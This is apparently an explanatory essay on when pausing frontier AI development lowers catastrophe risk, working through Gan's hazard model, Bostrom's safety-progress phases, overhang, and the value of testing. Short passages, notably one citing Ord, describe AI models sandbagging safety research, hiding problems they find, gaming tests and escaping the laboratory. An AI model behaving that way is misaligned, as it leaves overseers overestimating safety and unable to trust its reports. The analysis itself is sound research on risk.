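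The argument is about humanity's long-run survival, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow technology down. Acceleration may reduce the total danger while moving more of it into the lifetimes of people alive today. On a person-affecting view, that could be bad on balance, unless faster progress also saves enough of their lives.

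### Gan's scenario

Gan's model, from late 2026, includes both kinds of hazard and applies them to frontier AI alone. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and adding 0.693 to *S* halves them.

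Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example:

- At full speed, this takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.
- Under a "safety-case regime", outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The probability then falls to about 40 percent.
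- If the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader can afford about a year of delay.

These figures are judgments, because nobody has observed a takeoff or measured how much a safety-case regime would reduce the danger. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set the productivity of safety research. He also assumes that half of the danger at full speed is state hazard and half is step hazard, that computing power doubles every six months, and that by the end of the takeoff AI makes research ten times as fast for the same amount of computing power.

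Progress is therefore slow at first and then very fast. The laboratory takes about 15 months to reach the middle of the capability range and only three more to reach the top. Three quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. If the takeoff were more even, or early systems were already dangerous, the same 75 percent would be spread very differently.

### Slowing down when safety research achieves nothing

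Gan next considers the case where safety research produces no knowledge. He rescales the hazards so that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, with 0.693 each from state and step hazard. Any change in risk must then come from changes in the time the laboratory spends at each level.

The table shows how three rules change the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Each rule delays progress by up to a year. Gan repeated the calculation with a takeoff of 36 months, because the AI Futures Project's published forecasts allow for much slower takeoffs.

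| Rule | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power for capability research | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Lag on the models used for research | +16.8 | +14.5 |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 | −2.3 |

In the 18-month case, the limit on research computing cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the laboratory's computing power. The takeoff then lasts 30 months. The laboratory spends longer at every level, which adds about a third to the state hazard. Most of the extra time comes early, when the systems are still fairly safe, and this limits the increase.

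The lag makes the laboratory do its research with the model it had 21 months earlier. This slows research much more late in the takeoff, when new models are far better than old ones. The laboratory therefore spends longer with its most dangerous systems, and state hazard rises to about 2.6 times its full-speed level.

Gan gets both results by deliberately setting the benefit of research to zero, so they are not evidence that such rules would fail in practice. They would be a good reason to oppose the rules if researchers could learn nothing useful. But at the research productivity he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, both rules lower the risk.

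### Why an early pause can help without any research

It is surprising that a pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points when nobody learns anything from it. This is how it happens in Gan's model:

1. The laboratory stops for 12 months at the start of the takeoff. Its existing model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so the wait adds just 0.028.
2. Computing power continues to double every six months. When the pause ends, the laboratory has four times as much as when it stopped.
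3. Research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so the laboratory resumes at twice the speed it would otherwise have had at that level. It gradually catches up with the original schedule, so at each later level it has less extra computing power than at the start. Near the end it is about 35 percent faster.
4. The rest of the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The laboratory spends less time with its most dangerous systems, which saves 0.201 of state hazard.
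5. It still makes all the same advances, so step hazard does not change.

| Cumulative hazard | Full speed | 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard during the pause | None | 0.028 |
| State hazard during development | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The pause has to start early to reduce the risk. The risk it avoids is nearly the same at any start date, but the danger of waiting during the pause grows with the capability of the model the laboratory already has. A 12-month pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, and raises it by 7.7 points if it begins in month 15.

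The result also depends on computing power growing during the pause. If it stopped growing too, the laboratory would resume at its old speed and the pause would only add the 0.028, raising the probability of catastrophe to 75.7 percent. A pause that also stopped data center construction might therefore be slightly worse than one that stopped only research, if research achieved nothing and faster progress after the pause were no more dangerous.

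### Overhang

Overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow faster progress after it. In Gan's zero-productivity case, overhang is the only reason the pause helps, though critics usually treat it as a reason not to pause. As Gan reports, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends, and Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

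The disagreement is about whether speed itself is dangerous. In Gan's model, a laboratory that advances twice as fast has twice the step hazard per month for half as many months. But the laboratory has half as long to test each model before training the next, and people outside it have half as long to react. If the laboratory therefore misses more problems, step hazard per month grows more than proportionally with speed, and Gan acknowledges that the rush after a pause could then add risk.

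Combining his scenario with the exponent from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a rough estimate of how sharply hazard would have to rise with speed for the pause to increase risk. At an exponent of 2, the faster advances after the pause would add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause otherwise removes, so the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 78 percent instead of falling to 70. At an exponent of about 1.6, where doubling the speed roughly triples the step hazard per month, the pause would leave the probability unchanged.

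Nobody knows the true exponent or has a good way to measure it in advance. The 4.7-point reduction is therefore a poor argument for a pause, because it relies on a rush that may itself be dangerous. Overhang is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a moderate rush can reduce the total danger.

A regulator could also prevent the rush. After a year's pause in Gan's scenario, the laboratory needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original schedule. If the regulator enforced that limit, development would go no faster than without the pause. Even if researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would then raise the risk by only 0.7 points, whatever the exponent. That small increase would be worth accepting if the research had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

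### When high risk favors a pause and when it favors haste

Consider two cases, each with a probability of catastrophe of either 10 or 50 percent. In both, a year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. In the first case, existing systems are safe, and all of the danger comes from a single future advance. In the second, all of the danger comes from existing systems and is spread evenly over the next two years, after which a better system will make the world safe. A year's pause delays that system by a year.

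| Source of danger | Without a pause | With a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| A future advance | 10% | 9.0% |
| Existing systems | 10% | 13.5% |
| A future advance | 50% | 46.4% |
| Existing systems | 50% | 61.4% |

A higher risk makes the pause more valuable when the danger comes from a future advance, because the same research removes more danger, but more harmful when the danger comes from existing systems. With existing systems, the pause would lower the risk only if research removed more than about 39 percent of the danger a year, whether the risk is 10 or 50 percent.

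So high risk favors moving quickly if existing systems are already dangerous, the next ones will make the world safer, and nobody can withdraw the existing ones in the meantime. The second condition is doubtful for AI if more capable systems are harder to control, as Gan assumes. The third depends on who has the systems. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, so a pause need not prolong the danger, but it cannot recall a model that other people have already copied.

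High risk favors a pause if existing systems are fairly safe and most of the danger lies in later ones. Whether those later systems are dangerous to create or dangerous to have around, extra time for safety research is more useful before they exist. If speed itself adds danger, that is also a reason to go slowly after the pause.

A permanent halt would avoid step hazard completely, since the dangerous advances would never happen. But if existing systems carried even a small state hazard that nobody could remove, it would accumulate for as long as they remained.

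In Gan's zero-productivity case, one month with the final system adds as much state hazard as 21 years with the first. Developers who expect to need time for safety research should therefore take that time before building the most dangerous systems, unless they can do useful research only on those systems.

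## How much risk safety research removes during a pause

A pause lowers the risk from AI only if researchers remove more danger during it than the wait adds. Gan has a formula for this comparison. Suppose a laboratory stops for a month during the takeoff and then follows the path it would have followed anyway, one month late. The result depends on three quantities:

- *A*, the danger still ahead, is the cumulative hazard from now until the end of the takeoff.
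- *m* is the safety productivity, or how much of that later danger a month of safety research removes.
- *w*, the danger of standing still, is the monthly state hazard of the model the laboratory already has.

What researchers learn during the month lowers the hazard at every later moment by the same proportion, which saves about *mA*. Waiting adds *w*. Step hazard adds nothing, because the laboratory makes no advances during the pause. The value of the month, in cumulative hazard, is therefore

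v = mA − w.

At the start of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, so *A* is 1.386. The first model is fairly safe, with a *w* of 0.00235. Safety productivity is 0.0861, so a month of research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, of all later danger. The first month of a pause is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

Later months of a pause remove less risk because the earlier ones have already removed some of it. Gan shows that a pause of *d* months is worth (1 − e^(−md))/m months at the initial rate. A 12-month pause is therefore worth 7.48 months at the initial rate of 0.117 per month, which lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

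Gan chose the productivity of 8.3 percent a month to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 40 percent risk under strict regulation, so the 40 percent is an input to the model, not a prediction. If the group had expected regulation to leave a 60 percent risk, the same method would have given a productivity of 3.6 percent a month, and a 70 percent risk would have given 1.3 percent.

### Why the level of AI risk cancels out

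The month lowers the risk if *mA* is larger than *w*, or

m > w / A.

Suppose the full-speed risk is 10 percent instead of the 75 percent Gan assumes. The danger ahead then falls from 1.386 to 0.105. If the danger is spread over time in the same way, the danger of standing still falls from 0.00235 to 0.00018. Both are about 13 times smaller, so *w*/*A* does not change. A month of research that lowers the risk when it is 75 percent therefore also lowers it when it is 10 percent.

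The ratio does change during the takeoff. The next table applies Gan's formulas to four dates, with productivity at 8.3 percent a month.

| Month of the takeoff | Danger ahead | Danger of standing still, per month | Value of a month's pause | Productivity needed, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.8% |
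| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 24% |

If AI were safer, the numbers in the first three columns would be smaller, but those in the last column would stay the same. At the start of the takeoff, safety research has to remove only 0.2 percent of the later danger each month for a pause to lower the risk, whether the full-speed risk is 75, 10 or 5 percent. By month 17, it has to remove about a quarter each month.

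Gan also reran his scenario at full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent to find how productive research must be for a regulator to keep the monthly hazard below a cap without delaying development by more than a year. At every level of risk, research had to be at least 57 percent as productive as in his main scenario. This requirement stayed the same only because he tightened the cap along with the risk, from 0.0492 a month at 75 percent to 0.0037 at 10 percent. A cap that stayed at 0.0492 would be much easier to meet at the lower risks.

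It also cancels out only if *m* is the same at every level of risk, which may not be true. AI might be fairly safe because its problems are easy to fix, in which case a month of research would remove a larger share of the risk. Or it might be fairly safe because developers have already fixed the easy problems, in which case the share would be smaller. Someone who changes their estimate of the risk should ask whether the reason for the change also affects how fast research can reduce it.

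### Costs that stay the same when AI is safer

Deaths from other causes stay the same even if AI risk is lower. At the current death rate, about 0.06 percent of humanity dies each month, or 0.76 percent a year. The next table compares these deaths with the gain from a pause at the start of Gan's takeoff. For the first month, the table uses his formula for the fall in probability, e^(−H) × v, where *H* is the cumulative hazard without a pause.

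| Risk without a pause | Gain from the first month | Risk after a year's pause | Gain from the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 points | 82% | 17 points |
| 75% | 2.9 points | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 1.9% | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 0.08 points | 0.4% | 0.6 points |

If a catastrophe would kill everyone and safe AI would prevent all other deaths, the first month of a pause is worthwhile for present people at every level of risk in the table. At a risk of 5 percent, its gain is more than six times its loss. The gain falls below the loss only when the risk is under about 0.7 percent. At 1 percent, a short pause is worthwhile but a full year is not, because by the end of the year too little risk remains for research to remove.

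The first month of a pause gains about as much at a risk of 99 percent as at 5 percent, because removing 8 percent of the danger still leaves catastrophe almost certain at the higher risk. The later months help much more, so the small initial gain is a poor reason to give up on a pause. A full year gains 17 percentage points at 99 percent risk, compared with 3 at 5 percent.

All of these gains depend on research that removes 8.3 percent of the risk each month, or 64 percent a year. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder assumes 10 percent a year, or about 0.9 percent a month. At that rate, the first month of the pause gains only 0.25 points if the risk is 75 percent, 0.07 points if it is 10 percent and 0.03 points if it is 5 percent. The pause is then barely worthwhile for present people at a risk of 10 percent and not at 5 percent. The break-even risk rises from 0.7 percent to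 roughly 8 percent.

Binder and Gan both assumed a pace of safety research rather than measuring it. Binder picked a round number for an example, and Gan worked backward from a forecast. Replacing one assumption with the other changes the break-even level by a factor of more than ten.

### Who gets the computing power

How fast a laboratory learns during a pause depends on how it uses its computing power. In Gan's scenario, capability research uses half of the computing power before the pause, and safety research uses 5 percent. If the laboratory moves the whole capability share into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the first month of the pause is worth 0.255 instead of 0.117. If it uses all of its computing power to serve customers, it still learns at half the usual speed, because it can study its models in use, and the first month is worth about 0.057.

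Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. An elevenfold increase in computing power for safety research therefore only about doubles the speed of learning. Even using every computer for safety would raise it to 2.74 times the usual speed. Gan chose these assumptions for illustration, but some version of them seems likely, since researchers also need time to think of experiments and interpret the results.

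Gan compares the two kinds of pause over a full year, starting each at its best date and letting computing power continue to grow. Moving the computing power into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 55 percentage points, from 75 to about 20 percent, while giving that power to customers lowers the probability by only 12 points. A law that only banned capability research would allow either kind of pause.

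If safety research is half as productive, the first kind of pause lowers the probability by 35 points, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 21 points. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, for example by showing how to make models follow instructions more reliably. When Gan counts a fifth of the computing power used for safety research as capability research, the pause lowers the probability by 49 points instead of 55.

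### Why Gan favors an early pause

A month's pause becomes less valuable as Gan's takeoff proceeds. Pausing gets more dangerous because the laboratory has a more capable model. There is also less future risk to reduce, because the laboratory has already taken some of the risky steps that knowledge gained during the pause could have made safer. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause stops lowering the risk at month 15.9. This happens at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability research into safety, and at month 14.8 if it gives everything to customers.

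Waiting could still make sense if researchers learn more from stronger models, or if what they learn from weak models doesn't apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves capability research into safety. Afterwards, the laboratory uses just enough computing power to follow its original path a year late. In some cases, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. In others, only half of what researchers know at the start still applies at the end.

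| Productivity by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Gain from pausing at once | Gain from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

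Delaying the pause is clearly better only when safety research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge also fades. Even then, starting the pause in month 9 instead of immediately lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. The best dates for a pause do not depend on the full-speed risk, because changing that risk multiplies the value of every possible pause by the same factor.

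Tripling the productivity of research makes no difference on its own because the early pause, with twelve months at 2.16 times the usual pace, already removes almost 90 percent of all later danger. Better research can improve that result only slightly, while waiting gives up protection in the meantime.

For a pause of a single month, with productivity that triples and knowledge that fully carries over, Gan's formula puts the best time to pause at about month 11 instead of at the start. The gain from waiting is small, as the month is then worth 0.129 instead of 0.117. But the shift means that his preference for pausing at once depends partly on the length and effectiveness of the pause he studies. A laboratory that can stop for only a few weeks has more reason to wait.

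The best time to start a pause also depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a takeoff lasting 36 months instead of 18, the best start is month 26 if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. A pause starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, compared with 44 for an immediate pause. If knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, the best start is month 21, although waiting gains only about one point.

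### Bostrom's burst of safety progress

Bostrom expects the best time for research to come later, once AGI exists but before its developers have deployed it widely. He divides the work into phases:

- In Phase 1, AGI does not exist yet. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they cannot test their methods on the system that will matter. Progress is moderate.
- Phase 2a begins when developers have a system that is ready for use. Researchers can examine it directly, look for failures while they slowly increase its abilities, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Progress is very fast for a few weeks or months.
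- In Phase 2b, which lasts about a year, progress is still fast, but researchers have already found the easiest improvements.
- In Phase 2c, progress slows to about the pace of Phase 1 for several years.
- In Phase 2d, only fundamental problems remain, and progress is very slow from then on.

If safety research advances in a burst and then slows, the best pause usually begins when AGI becomes available and lasts a few months or a few years. After that, the deaths that continue during the pause outweigh the benefits of the slower research.

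Suppose, for illustration, that research lowers the launch risk at a rate of 90 percent a year for the first three months after AGI exists, a fall of 44 percent over those months. The rate then drops to 50 percent a year for the next twelve months, 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 1 percent a year after that. If only length of life counts and the death rate is 0.76 percent a year, Bostrom's rule for present people gives the following pauses.

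| Launch risk when AGI first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 0.6% |
| 5% | 15 months | 1.4% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 6 years 3 months | 8.3% |

The best pause is 15 months whether the launch risk is 5 percent or 20 percent. At either level, the pause is worth continuing while research removes half of the risk every year, but not once research slows to removing 10 percent a year. At a risk of 50 percent, the pause is worth continuing through the slower phase too, although with Bostrom's own mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year, the best pause would again be 15 months. When progress comes in a burst, the length of the best pause depends more on when the burst ends than on the exact level of risk.

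The early burst of safety progress also limits how much longer people should wait if they are less likely to die during the pause. Bostrom considers a case in which mortality falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the best pauses are longer, but not dramatically so, because people gain little by waiting after the first year or so, even though they also lose little.

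Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is then to reach AGI faster than developers otherwise would. In one example, AGI would normally take five years, but the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. If a few months of safety work on the finished system achieve as much as several years of work on weaker ones, reaching it sooner saves lives without making the launch much more dangerous.

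This argument for speed is weaker than the argument for a late pause. The model places all the danger at launch, so it leaves out the risk of an accident while the laboratory rushes through Phase 1. The plan also fails if the laboratory hurries to AGI and then cannot pause, for instance because competitors are close behind. It would then have given up the slower research of Phase 1 without getting the faster research meant to replace it.

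### Holding a finished system without releasing it

Bostrom and Gan disagree more about the danger of pausing than about research. In Bostrom's model, a finished AGI is harmless until its developers launch it, so people die of other causes during the pause but not from the AI. In Gan's scenario, the final model has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, even after all the safety research the laboratory does at full speed. Pausing with that model for one month would carry a 45 percent risk of catastrophe.

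Suppose launching the final system has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.693. If holding the system back still carries a hazard of 0.6 a month, research would have to remove 58 percent of the launch danger every month for the pause to lower the risk. If good security reduces the hazard to 0.006 a month, the required share falls to 0.9 percent. Bostrom's late pause therefore makes sense for a system that developers can study in isolation, but not for one that can escape from the laboratory or that many customers already use.

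A developer who plans to pause late would need to build secure facilities well in advance, so that *w* is small when the pause begins. Building them takes time but does not require halting development. However, research on how to contain powerful systems may be a good use of an early pause.

Gan's main scenario also counts no danger after the end of the takeoff, because he assumes that a highly capable AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. In that scenario, a pause at the very end has almost no remaining danger to reduce. Delaying the last stages becomes much more valuable when he adds danger that continues after the takeoff. The lag on research models, which slows the laboratory most near the end, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 percentage points in the main scenario and by 30 percentage points when the danger from the final model continues.

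The AI Futures Project recommends a late pause. Its Plan A would stop at AI that outperforms top experts, in the mid-2030s, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Gan's takeoff ends at the same point. The plan makes sense if the most dangerous step is from this level to much more capable systems, and if people can control the expert-level systems while they work on the problem.

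### How much would a five-year pause achieve?

People who follow the debate closely differ widely on how much safer a pause would make AI. In an online discussion of the trade-off between extinction risk and delay, one participant thought a well-timed pause or slowdown of up to five years could easily halve the risk, and perhaps reduce it by more, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work.

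Another participant doubted that delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, however long or well timed it was, but admitted to having said little in support of this claim. In a separate exchange about advocacy for a pause, someone with a similar view said they would oppose a five-year delay if it lowered the risk by only 0.001 percentage points. They would seriously consider supporting one that lowered it by about 10 points, but they found such a large effect implausible. One person replied that five years would lower the risk by about 10 points. Another said that a pause would lower the risk by at least 10 percent and probably a lot more, that five years would be only a start, and that governments should lift the pause only once certain conditions were met.

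At the current rate, about 3.8 percent of humanity would die during a five-year pause. A 10-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would be more than twice that figure, while a reduction of 0.001 points would be nearly 4,000 times too small to match it. These hypothetical reductions are so far apart that, for anyone who counts deaths and extinction risk in the same way, choosing between them determines whether the pause is worthwhile. Most remaining disagreements about values would not change the answer.

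Between these extremes, the case for a pause depends partly on people's values. The participant who expected the risk to halve was willing to delay AI by a year for each 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk removed. The doubter thought ordinary moral opinion was closer to 1 point a year. If the risk is 10 percent and a five-year pause halves it, the average reduction is 1 point a year, which is ten times the first threshold and equal to the second. If the risk is 2 percent, the average reduction is 0.2 points a year, which meets only the first threshold, so the two would disagree about the pause even if they agreed that research would halve the risk.

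In a related thread, a participant argued that even the stricter standard of 1 point a year would justify a delay of about ten years. During the delay, people would use controlled AI systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts, both for safety research and to reduce deaths from other causes, which would make the pause more productive and less harmful. This plan requires reaching near-expert AI first, so it is another argument for pausing late.

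Halving the risk in five years means reducing it by an average of about 13 percent a year, which is close to Binder's 10 percent and far below Gan's 64 percent. At Gan's rate, five years of research would remove more than 99 percent of the risk. His figure therefore suits a short period of intense work better than a long pause, and even a strong supporter of pausing may find it too high as an average over several years. Gan's rate could still be consistent with a lower long-term average if most of the progress comes early, as Bostrom expects once AGI exists.

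If the doubters are right, a higher estimate of AI risk does not strengthen the case for a pause. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and five years of research lower it by 0.001 percentage points. Research would then remove 0.01 percent of the risk in total, far less than the 0.2 percent a month that Gan's scenario requires even at the safest moment. Unless the pause helped in some other way, it would increase the risk, even if the initial risk were 50 percent.

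Kokotajlo holds a third position. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks humanity can probably solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but not within three months. He also expects that humanity will not solve it in time, and Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved. On this view, a few months of delay may bring useful progress but leave the main danger in place. Safety research could then be highly productive on average over a long pause even though the first months look disappointing, and a government that judged the pause by those months might end it too early.

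### Can AI speed up the research?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei argues that slowing capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two to work. Gan reports that Amodei also thinks today's models make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can use. Amodei's view may be biased because his company sells such models, though he is using the claim to argue for slower development.

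If he is right, a pause now would achieve more than the same pause would have in 2023. In one version of Gan's scenario, safety research benefits fully from the growth of computing power, as it might if AI systems did much of the work. In that version, a year's pause that moves capability research into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 68 percentage points instead of 55.

But the same models speed up capability research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher warns that AI may accelerate programming and capability research more than alignment or governance. Society would then be less prepared when it reached any given level of capability, even if safety research had also sped up. This is an argument for a pause, because during a halt in capability research AI can keep helping with safety without bringing the next dangerous system closer.

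Ord also points out that a model with its own goals could pass them on to the successor it helps design. Such a model might deliberately do poor safety research or hide the problems it finds. Researchers would then overestimate their progress, and the error would be greatest with the most capable assistants. The burst of progress in Bostrom's Phase 2a depends partly on help from the system whose safety is in doubt. It would still be useful for researchers to examine that system directly, but its own reports about its safety would be weak evidence.

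### Why nobody has measured safety productivity

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. Researchers can measure many related things, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test, or how much faster a team finds flaws with the help of AI. To turn such a result into *m*, they would also need to know how much of the danger comes from that kind of failure, and whether the improvement would last in a much more capable model. A technique that halves deception in tests might remove half of the danger, or almost none of it if the models that matter most can recognize tests and behave well in them.

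Even unusually informative tests would not measure a month's progress well. Bostrom considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a month of research at Gan's rate lowers it to about 9.2 percent. Detecting that change with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 independent tests before the research and 10,000 after. A few dozen tests could distinguish a system with an 80 percent risk from one with a 10 percent risk, but could not show whether a pause is worth continuing for another month.

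Existing surveys don't show how much risk safety research removes either. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, while many people were working on AI safety. Their work may still have reduced the risk, because AI also became more capable and the estimates might have risen further without the research. To estimate the effect of research, a survey would have to ask each respondent for two probabilities, one with an extra year of safety research and one without. The answers would still be opinions, but the difference between them would reflect how much risk respondents think a year of research removes.

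Researchers could also test how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models by developing a method on an old model and trying it unchanged on newer ones. If the method keeps most of its effect over several generations, that supports an early pause. If it stops working after one or two, a laboratory that can pause only once should save that pause for later models, provided it can keep those models secure. These experiments don't require estimating the probability of catastrophe, and companies that keep their old models could start them without a pause.

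## Choosing when the level of risk is unknown

In the models so far, the launch risk is a known number. But published estimates range from a few percent to near certainty, and some of that disagreement might disappear as researchers study more capable systems. A pause can then be worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because it gives people time to find out whether they should launch.

Suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 5 or 45 percent. Suppose also that a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and never launching is worth 70, which is close to its value in Jones's second model when AI halves the death rate and curvature is 2. The average risk is 25 percent, so launching today is worth 75. That is more than never launching is worth, so people who have to decide now should launch.

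Now suppose a year of testing would reveal which risk is the true one. If it is 5 percent, people launch and get 95. If it is 45 percent, launching would yield only 55, so they hold off and get 70. The average is 82.5, which is 7.5 more than they get by acting on the average risk. In Jones's model, a year's delay lowers the value by less than 1 on this scale, so the gain from testing is much larger than the loss from waiting. Testing also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 2.5 percent without making the system safer, because people launch only if the risk is 5 percent.

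Waiting has value because nobody can undo a launch. If people could shut down a dangerous system before it did any harm, they could launch immediately and learn from what happened. Waiting keeps open the choice of whether to launch, a benefit economists call option value.

A test has no value if people would make the same choice whatever the result. Launching is better than never launching up to an expected risk of 30 percent, so if the two possible risks were 15 and 25 percent, launching would be better in both cases. A test can also be too inaccurate to change the choice. With risks of 5 and 45 percent, a test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 3.5 points, but one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even a bad result leaves the expected risk at 29 percent.

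Tests can also justify a launch that people would otherwise reject. If the two risks are 5 and 65 percent, the average is 35 percent, so without a test it is better never to launch. A perfect test raises the value from 70 to 82.5. But if the dangerous system recognizes the test and always passes it, people who trust the result launch in both cases and get 65, which is less than the 70 they would get without the test.

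### Bostrom's testing model

People who discover that a system is dangerous can also keep working on it. Suppose, in Bostrom's basic model of present people's lives, that the mortality rate is the one he uses and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. Today's risk is either 2 or 50 percent, with equal probability. People who acted on the average, 26 percent, would wait 3.2 years before launching. With a perfect test, they would launch at once if the risk was 2 percent and wait 9.4 years if it was 50 percent. The test would raise average remaining life from about 1,056 to 1,141 years.

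Bostrom also adds imperfect tests to his model of the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. The risk is equally likely to start at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. People update their beliefs after each result and decide whether to launch or wait.

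Suppose AGI already exists and research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first three tests then come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. After three tests, the average risk is about 9 percent if the system has passed them all and 47 percent if it has failed them all.

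The next table gives the average wait after AGI arrives under the best policy. The second column is the yearly fall in risk both before AGI and in the five slower years after the burst.

| AGI arrives | Ordinary research | 1% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 8.9 years |
| In 5 years | 5% | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
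| In 10 years | 5% | 5 months | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| In 20 years | 5% | 4 months | 9 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 10% | None | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |

People usually wait even when a system's risk is 1 percent, because they do not know at first that it is safe. The waits are shorter when AGI arrives later, because researchers have already reduced the risk by then. Bostrom describes the seven levels as risks at the moment AGI first exists, but his results fit only if the levels are today's risks, before that research.

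Bostrom measures what the tests add by comparing this policy with the best fixed pause for people who start with the same beliefs but never test.

| AGI arrives | Ordinary research | Average wait without and with tests | Risk at launch without and with tests | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
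| In 5 years | 5% | 1.3 and 3.2 years | 20.2% and 17.3% | 1.3% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.3 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

Testing can shorten or lengthen the average wait. In the second row, it shortens the wait by an average of two years but slightly raises the average risk at launch. People are still better off because they no longer hold back systems that keep passing the tests. A law that fixes the length of a pause in advance would delay systems by the same amount whether or not they keep passing.

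The gains are small because the tests are rare and crude. Bostrom says they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Better tests would help more, and researchers might also learn from failures what to fix. But he assumes that dangerous systems don't hide their danger to pass the tests and that decision-makers act on the results. The starting beliefs are also unusually pessimistic, averaging a 50 percent risk. Someone already confident that the risk is between 5 and 10 percent would learn much less from the tests.

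### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Bostrom's tests take place before the system is in wide use, when some dangers may be hard to find. Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a technology while people are still learning about its harms.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies technologies like generative AI that raise productivity across many sectors but may be misused. Society learns about the danger over time, and scaling back later may be difficult. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. Early restraint limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful, and the benefits lost in the first years can be fairly small.

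They find that if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason for slower adoption. A more productive AI brings larger benefits but would also do more harm if misused, so it is more important to learn about the danger first. Companies will not choose the best pace on their own if other people bear part of the damage.

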